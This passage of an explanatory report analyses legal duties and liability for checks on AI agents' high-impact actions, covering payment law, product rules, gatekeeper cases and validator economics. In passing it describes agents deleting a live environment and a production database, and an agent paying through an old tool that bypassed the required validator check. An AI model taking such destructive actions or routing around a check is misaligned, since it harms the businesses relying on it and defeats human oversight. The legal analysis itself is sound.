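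If so, rules for particular gateways may be more practical than one rule for all agents. For example, requiring cloud companies to delay every permanent deletion by 48 hours would protect customers whether the command came from an agent, an employee or a faulty script. Railway has already made that change voluntarily.

### Does a general duty exist anywhere?

None of the texts above creates a general duty, which would have to be legally binding, cover high-impact agent actions in every industry, and require a check before the action runs.

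These texts impose no general duty to check an AI agent's high-impact actions before execution in the EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore or Australia. The EU's AI Act is the closest law, but its general duty covers only high-risk systems and requires the ability to intervene, not prior approval. Singapore's framework covers high-impact agent actions and calls for a check before execution, but it is not legally binding. The American and British trading rules are binding and apply before execution, but they cover only trading. Other countries, or regulators of particular industries, may have gone further.

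The earlier examples show how much this leaves to the operator. None of these binding rules would have required a check on the $480,000 payment, the deletion of PocketOS's database or the change to the gym's waiting list. Singapore's guidance would have recommended one for the payment and the deletion, but it might not have covered the waiting list unless the operator had classed that change as high-stakes.

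A general duty would also need a definition of "high-impact" that covers the waiting list without catching almost every email an agent sends.

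## Who pays when a check fails?

When an agent's action loses money, whoever suffered the loss bears it unless a contract, a statute or a court shifts it to someone else. A liability rule settles in advance who pays. It also affects behavior, because people take more care to avoid losses they will have to pay for.

In most of the earlier examples, one company owned the money and ran the agent. In this one, the company (the principal) owns the money but hires another firm (the operator) to run the agent, which comes from a developer. An independent validator charges $50 to check each payment. If a thief gets the $480,000, the thief owes it back, but the company may never find them.

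### Five ways to fail

The table lists what each party could have done to prevent five different failures.

| Failure | Principal | Operator | Developer | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on false evidence | Protect its supplier records | Show the validator recent edits to those records | Little | Look for an older phone number |
| Approval despite a visible fault | Little | Question the new account itself | Make the agent flag new accounts | Act on what it already knew |
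| Payment never reached the check | Ask its bank to refuse unsigned payments | Remove every other payment route | Make sure updates don't disable the check | Nothing |
| Sound payment refused | Keep its records up to date | Provide a quick appeal | Little | Investigate properly |
| Correct refusal overridden | Demand new evidence first | Block overrides without such evidence | Little | Give a clear reason |

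A common principle in law and economics is to place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

In the first case, a thief changes the supplier's phone number in the company's records and then the bank account. The validator phones the number on file, and an accomplice confirms the account. If the validator did everything its contract required, the company should bear the loss, because it controlled the records. But if the contract required the validator to check for recent changes to the phone number and it failed to do so, the validator was careless and should pay.

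In the second case, the supplier tells the validator that it has not changed banks, and an employee of the validator approves the payment anyway. The validator should clearly pay, but if it had to cover the whole loss, the developer would have less reason to improve an agent that proposes such payments.

In the third case, the agent uses an old payment tool that still has a working credential. The validator never received the payment to check, so it should owe nothing. The operator should pay, unless an update from the developer disabled the check without warning. *Agent Liability and Insurance* (2026) describes a similar failure at Amazon, where an internal coding agent called Kiro deleted a live environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon called the incident "user error". The company had a two-person approval process but had never extended it to agents.

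In the fourth case, the new account is genuine, but the validator phones the wrong supplier and refuses the payment. The delay costs the company about $2,000, which the validator should pay because it was careless. If the validator had phoned the right supplier and the staff had given conflicting answers, the refusal would have been reasonable, and the company should bear the loss as a cost of having a check.

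In the fifth, the validator correctly refuses, and the company's treasurer overrides the refusal to meet a deadline. The company should bear this loss. If the validator had to pay even after refusing, it would have less reason to refuse.

These answers depend on knowing which failure occurred. Vogel describes a simulated crisis in which senior executives could not reconstruct what an agent had done because their mock company's records were too thin. They also found that its supplier contracts did not establish who was responsible for an agent's mistakes. Erik P proposes that each agent's credential name its developer and operator, and that signed receipts support insurance claims and legal cases. This would help identify the third and fifth failures, where the receipt is missing or shows a refusal. It would help less with the first, because a receipt for a call to an accomplice looks like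 any other receipt.

### What existing law covers

Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that most legal systems impose liability only on a legal person, such as a human or a company, so a court has to attribute an AI agent's action to somebody else.

Contracts are the easiest way to settle who pays among the four parties. The parties can agree on a different rule for each of the five failures, but a validator will often try to limit its liability to the fee it charged. Contracts also don't bind outsiders, such as the stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

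Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. For example, an employee authorized to order goods can commit the employer to pay for them. Courts will probably treat an AI agent's order as the act of the company that authorized it to place orders. In a Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to give. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

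Outsiders usually have to sue for negligence. According to a California Legislature analysis, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. The gym customer could find each of these hard to prove. It isn't clear what precautions a reasonable operator takes with a booking assistant, and courts are often reluctant to compensate someone for purely financial losses if they had no contract with the defendant.

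Liability also differs between agents and employees. If a careless employee had removed the customer from the list in the course of their work, the employer would usually be liable even if it had supervised the employee well. An AI agent is not an employee, so the customer may have to prove that the operator or developer was itself careless.

#### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule would presumably also apply to a validator that uses an AI model to judge payments.

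Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The Senate committee noted that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case, and that no defendant was known to have used the autonomy defence successfully. The law rules out that defence before it could become established, but it doesn't determine which of the four parties should pay the $480,000.

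#### The EU's product rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the European Union's rules on defective products and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so it can cover both an agent and a program that checks the agent. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

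When a court decides whether a product meant to prevent damage was defective, it must consider any failure to prevent that damage. This could matter a great deal for automated validators. Suppose a home assistant deletes its owner's family photographs, and a safety program that should have blocked the deletion allows it. The owner could argue that both products were defective. The manufacturers can't use a contract to limit what they owe the owner, and neither can reduce its share by pointing to the other's failure.

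The directive also makes technical cases easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

But the company could not recover its $480,000 under the directive, which compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for them. Car-rental firms like PocketOS's customers couldn't use it to claim for lost bookings either. A human validator's opinion isn't a product, so replacing a validator program with a person could leave a consumer with one fewer manufacturer to sue.

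#### How large are the gaps?

Legal writers disagree about how much the law needs to change. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch would make targeted refinements to existing law because unusual problems arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties.

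Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, 2 December), finds that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". For example, the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to get when an agent acted on its own.

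The US administration prefers liability to new safety rules, but Stanciuc notes that it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent would be liable. Two proposals in Congress focus on developers. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. A draft from Representative Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

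Liability is harder to assign when agents delegate to other agents in complicated chains. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a principal who delegates a task to one agent, which divides it among teams of others. Srinivasan (2026) points out that AB 316 and the EU's AI Act assume a simpler arrangement, with one developer, one business that deploys the system and perhaps one user. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that trace who did what.

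Herbosch's view fits the supplier payment quite well, because the four parties can settle most of the questions by contract, but it fits the waiting list much less well, because the stranger had no contract with anyone who ran or built the agent.

### How payment law uses checks

Banks and their customers have long had to decide who pays when a payment goes wrong. Payment law in both the United States and the EU gives a particular verification check legal consequences.

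#### Security procedures in the United States

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, governs most wire transfers between businesses. The Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders* contains Arizona's version of the main rule. If a company authorised a payment, or agency law binds the company to it, the payment is the company's responsibility. A payment that nobody authorised can also count as the company's if three conditions hold:

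- The bank and the company agreed on a security procedure for verifying payment orders.
- The procedure was commercially reasonable.
- The bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and the company's written instructions.

A court decides whether the procedure was reasonable by considering what the customer wanted, the size and frequency of its usual payments, what other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. If the customer rejects a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees in writing to be bound by it, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable.

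Suppose the bank offers to phone the treasurer about every payment above $250,000. The company declines because the calls would slow down its agent, and signs an agreement to rely on the agent's credential alone. If a thief then steals the credential and sends $480,000, the company will probably bear the loss. It might still avoid the loss under the next section of Article 4A if it can prove that the thief didn't get in through the company's staff, systems or information.

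The security procedure checks who sent an order, but not whether the money is going to the right place. In the original example, the agent uses the company's genuine credential to pay a thief's account. The company gave the agent the power to make payments, so the bank can argue that the company authorised this one, and the security procedure makes little difference to who bears the loss.

This law divides responsibility sensibly. The bank has to offer a good check and keep evidence that the check was followed, while a customer who insists on a weaker one accepts the risk. An operator and its customer could adopt the same arrangement for an agent. Applying it to the stranger at the gym would be unfair, because the stranger never agreed to any procedure.

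#### The EU's payee-name check

Since 9 October 2025, the European Union has required banks in the euro area to offer a check aimed at misdirected payments. When a customer enters a name and an account number, the bank asks the recipient's bank whether they match. If they don't, the customer receives a warning before authorising the payment. If they almost match, the customer sees the account holder's real name.

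The bank must not let this check prevent the customer from going ahead, so it is a soft block. But it changes who pays:

| What happened | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The bank did the check properly, and the customer ignored a warning | Normally the customer |
| The customer's bank failed to do the check, and the payment went astray as a result | The customer's bank, which must refund the payment |
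| The recipient's bank caused that failure | The recipient's bank, which must compensate the customer's bank |

The bank also has to tell customers how ignoring a warning affects their right to a refund.

This works well if a person receives the warning. If an agent receives it, the company could lose its claim to a refund because its software continued past a message that no employee saw. An operator should therefore make any mismatch a hard block in its own system, even though the bank can't.

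The rules also let businesses opt out of the check when they submit several payments together, as an agent paying the day's invoices might. A company that opts out gets no warning and probably can't claim that the bank should have given one.

New EU payment rules will change this arrangement. The Council of the EU adopted them on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reported that day that the rules still had to be published in the EU's Official Journal. The parts on payee checks will apply 27 months after the rules enter into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

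Published summaries disagree about what will happen when a name and account don't match. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* describes an early warning, while TechRadar's *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees* describes a compulsory rejection. A rejection would protect a company even if its agent ignores warnings.

Freshfields, a law firm, also describes a new duty on banks to refund consumers who are tricked into authorising a payment by a fraudster impersonating their bank. The consumer has to tell the bank and the police without undue delay, and the bank doesn't have to pay if it proves fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. The duty doesn't cover a company tricked by someone impersonating its supplier.

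### Validators as gatekeepers

In legal scholarship, a gatekeeper is someone who can prevent wrongdoing by withholding cooperation, such as an auditor who can refuse to approve a company's accounts. Kraakman (1986) argued in *Gatekeepers* that making gatekeepers liable is worthwhile only when four conditions hold: penalties on the wrongdoers are insufficient, gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to act, they can reliably stop the wrongdoing whatever the wrongdoer would prefer, and the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

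The fraudulent payment meets the first two conditions, since the thief may be out of reach and a validator has little at stake beyond its fee and reputation. It meets the third only if the payment can't run without the validator's approval and nobody can turn to a different validator. Making the publisher of a score liable would therefore achieve much less if everyone is free to ignore the score. The fourth condition depends on the type of action. A phone call about a bank account is quick, but investigating whether a large software change is safe could take days.

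Courts have often protected gatekeepers from claims by people who didn't hire them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts that an auditor had carelessly approved. New York's highest court left open a claim for fraud but rejected the lender's negligence claim because it feared that auditors would otherwise owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of people.

Britain's House of Lords took a similar view of ship inspectors in 1995. A surveyor for a classification society, an organisation that certifies ships, had let the *Nicholas H* continue its voyage after temporary repairs to a cracked hull. The ship sank with cargo worth about $6 million. The cargo's owners recovered about $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was limited by law, and sued the society for the rest. They lost by four votes to one, partly because the judges did not want to upset how risk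 was already divided between shipowners and cargo owners.

Courts ruled less consistently in the case of the French breast-implant maker PIP, which had secretly filled implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products, but must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if it has evidence that a product may break the rules. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

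The Court of Justice's distinction resembles the difference between the first two failures in the payment example. A validator that approved a payment because the fraud was hidden has a much better defence than one that detected a warning sign and approved the payment anyway.

Validators may also try to protect themselves with disclaimers such as "do not rely on this score". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected its argument that users can check the information for themselves. The case concerned a company's own public statements rather than a paid check, so it doesn't settle the matter for validators. But it suggests that a disclaimer won't always work, especially if the validator's score is meant to save somebody else from checking.

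### How much liability makes a validator careful?

Suppose the validator can do a quick check or spend another $30 on a careful one. With the quick check, 0.7% of all payments are wrong and still get through. With the careful one, 0.2% are, which is the earlier result when 2% of payments are wrong and a phone call misses a tenth of them. The careful check therefore cuts the chance of a $480,000 loss by half a percentage point, and saves the company an average of

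0.005 × $480,000 = $2,400

That is 80 times what it costs. But if the validator's contract only requires it to refund its $50 fee after a mistake, taking care saves the validator

0.005 × $50 = $0.25

A validator motivated only by money would do the quick check. Concern for its reputation may change that, but only if customers can find out how often it makes mistakes.

Let c be the cost of taking care, d the reduction in the chance of a loss, and X the amount the validator must pay after a wrong approval. Taking care is worthwhile for the validator if

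dX > c

or X > c / d. Here that means $30 / 0.005, or $6,000. The validator doesn't need to face anything close to the full $480,000 to have a good reason to make the call.

The minimum for X is higher if the validator sometimes avoids paying. According to Vogel, a security control detected only 11 of the 59 incidents in Manifold's record. If people trace only half of all wrong approvals to the validator, X must be at least $12,000.

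#### Paying for wrongful refusals

A validator that pays only for wrong approvals can avoid paying by refusing everything, so the contract should also charge it for wrong refusals. At the earlier ratio of 240 to 1, a validator that pays $12,000 for a wrong approval should pay $50 for a wrong refusal.

A careful validator would spend $30 checking each payment and expect to pay about $24 for wrong approvals (0.2% of $12,000) and about $1 for wrongful refusals. It would have to charge at least $55 instead of $50, an increase of $5 for a saving of $2,400.

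#### The problems with full liability

If the validator had to repay the full $480,000 after every wrong approval, even when it had been careful, it would pay an average of $960 per payment and need to charge at least $990. The company might accept this price because it would in effect insure the company against a loss it now bears.

A problem arises when customers carry different risks and the validator can't tell them apart. Suppose half of its customers keep excellent records and have a remaining risk of 0.02%, while the other half have a risk of 0.38%. The average is still 0.2%, so the validator charges everyone $990. But the careful customers cost it about $126 each, including the $30 for checking, so they have a strong reason to leave. If they do, the validator must raise its price to about $1,854 for the customers who remain. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warned that strict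 liability can drive law-abiding clients out of a market in much this way.

Making the validator pay only when it was careless avoids most of this problem, because a careful validator would owe nothing. But courts make mistakes. If a court would wrongly find a careful validator careless in one case out of ten, the expected cost is

0.002 × 0.1 × $480,000 = $96

per payment, almost twice the original fee. Some validators would raise their prices, and others would stop checking large payments. With a cap of $12,000, the same mistakes by courts would cost only $2.40 per payment.

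#### When the validator can't pay

A validator with $100,000 can't pay a $480,000 claim in full. For a single payment, the shortfall mainly reduces what the claimant recovers. The validator still has a reason to take care because it could lose everything it owns. Taking care is worth $500 to it and costs $30.

Failures that affect many payments at once are more dangerous. Suppose a fault in the validator's software has a 5% chance of causing 50 wrong payments of $480,000 each in one day, a total of $24 million. Preventing this would be worth up to $1.2 million to the validator's customers. But the validator can't lose more than its $100,000, so it would have a financial reason to spend only up to $5,000 on prevention. Raising its legal liability would make no difference, because it already couldn't pay for the full loss.

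For the most capable AI systems, Ramakrishnan (2026) goes further, arguing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the harm is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, partly because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan calls for governments or credibly neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. The argument concerns AI models that could cause very large losses, but the reasoning also applies to a small validator that protects many customers.

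### Caps, insurance and deposits

Every arrangement in the table has a weakness, even the two that could both motivate the validator and fully repay the company. The third column gives the average saving from careful checking, before subtracting the $30 cost of checking.

| Arrangement | Most the company can recover | Validator's saving from taking care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of the fee | $50 | $0.25 | Almost no reason to take care |
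| $12,000 cap | $12,000 | $60 | Most of the loss stays with the company |
| Full liability, wealthy validator | $480,000 | $2,400 | High prices, refusals or withdrawal |
| Full liability, validator with $100,000 | $100,000 | $500 | Little protection against shared failures |
| Insurance, with the validator paying the first $12,000 | $480,000 | $60 | The insurer may exclude AI losses |
| $12,000 deposit | $12,000 | $60 | Somebody has to hold the money and judge the claim |

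Capping the validator's liability and insuring the rest seems best for the supplier payment. Liability up to the cap gives the validator a reason to be careful, and the insurance repays the company. The insurer would cover the other $468,000 of each loss, so it would have to charge an average of $936 per payment plus its own costs, or less if the company reduces the risk further.

Insurance can make a validator less careful, because the validator no longer bears the whole loss. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo on compulsory cover for AI companies, argues that insurers can limit this effect by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging riskier customers more and supervising them directly. According to the memo, problems remain when a defendant has no money or many customers suffer losses at once. It might also make sense for an insurer to choose the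 validator, since the insurer would have to pay if a lenient one approved a fraud.

But suitable insurance may be hard to find. According to a report cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks comes from "silent" cover, in policies that neither include nor exclude AI. A company with such a policy may not find out whether the agent's mistake is covered until after it makes a claim.

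CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, which could help insurers judge the risks better. It also proposes that the US government prepare to cover part of any catastrophic loss that hits many customers at once, as it does for nuclear accidents. Public cover would help only with extreme losses, not with an ordinary business loss such as a $480,000 fraud.

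A validator can put up a deposit in advance and forfeit it after a wrong approval, as in the "slashing" that ERC-8004 leaves to others. The money is then already available when a check fails. But the deposit has to stay locked long enough for errors to come to light, and half of the incidents in Manifold's record took more than 70 days to do so. A validator that checks 100 payments a day and locks up $12,000 for each one for 70 days would need $84 million.

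A shared pool would be much cheaper. If 0.2% of all payments were wrongly approved, those 7,000 payments would include about 14 mistakes, which would cost $168,000 in total. A pool of $300,000 would nearly always be enough if the mistakes were independent, but a single fault that affected many payments could empty it.

### Should passing a check protect the operator?

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows a particular procedure. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given companies a form of safe harbour for certified AI systems. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, certification by an approved private organisation would have created a presumption that the company was not liable, which an injured person could try to rebut.

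Safe harbours can encourage operators to adopt checks. An operator that bears the same liability with or without a check may decide that the check isn't worth its cost, especially if most of the harm would fall on others. A safe harbour also gives operators more certainty about what the law requires.

If passing the check protected the operator from every claim, the operator would have no reason to do anything beyond it. Suppose the operator could spend $100 on better monitoring and reduce the remaining risk of a wrong payment from 0.2% to 0.1%. This would reduce the average loss by $480, but the operator would save none of that money. The operator would also have a reason to look for the most lenient validator whose approval qualified for the protection.

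A narrower safe harbour would keep most of the benefit. It could protect the operator only if the validator approved the exact action, the operator gave the validator all the relevant facts it had, and someone other than the operator chose the validator. The protection should cover only the question the validator examined. For example, if the validator confirmed only the supplier's account, the safe harbour shouldn't protect an operator whose agent paid the same invoice twice.

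The EU's product directive is even more cautious. If a product breaks a safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, a court presumes that it was defective. A product that meets the requirements isn't presumed free of defects, although the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. A law on agent checks could similarly count a skipped check heavily against the operator but treat a passed check only as evidence of care.

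These protections shouldn't reduce what the operator owes to people who never agreed to the risk. The stranger on the gym's waiting list shouldn't have to work out whether the operator, developer or validator made the mistake. It would be fairer to let the stranger claim from the operator, which could then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The product directive similarly already lets consumers claim the full amount from any one of several liable manufacturers, which then divide the cost among themselves.
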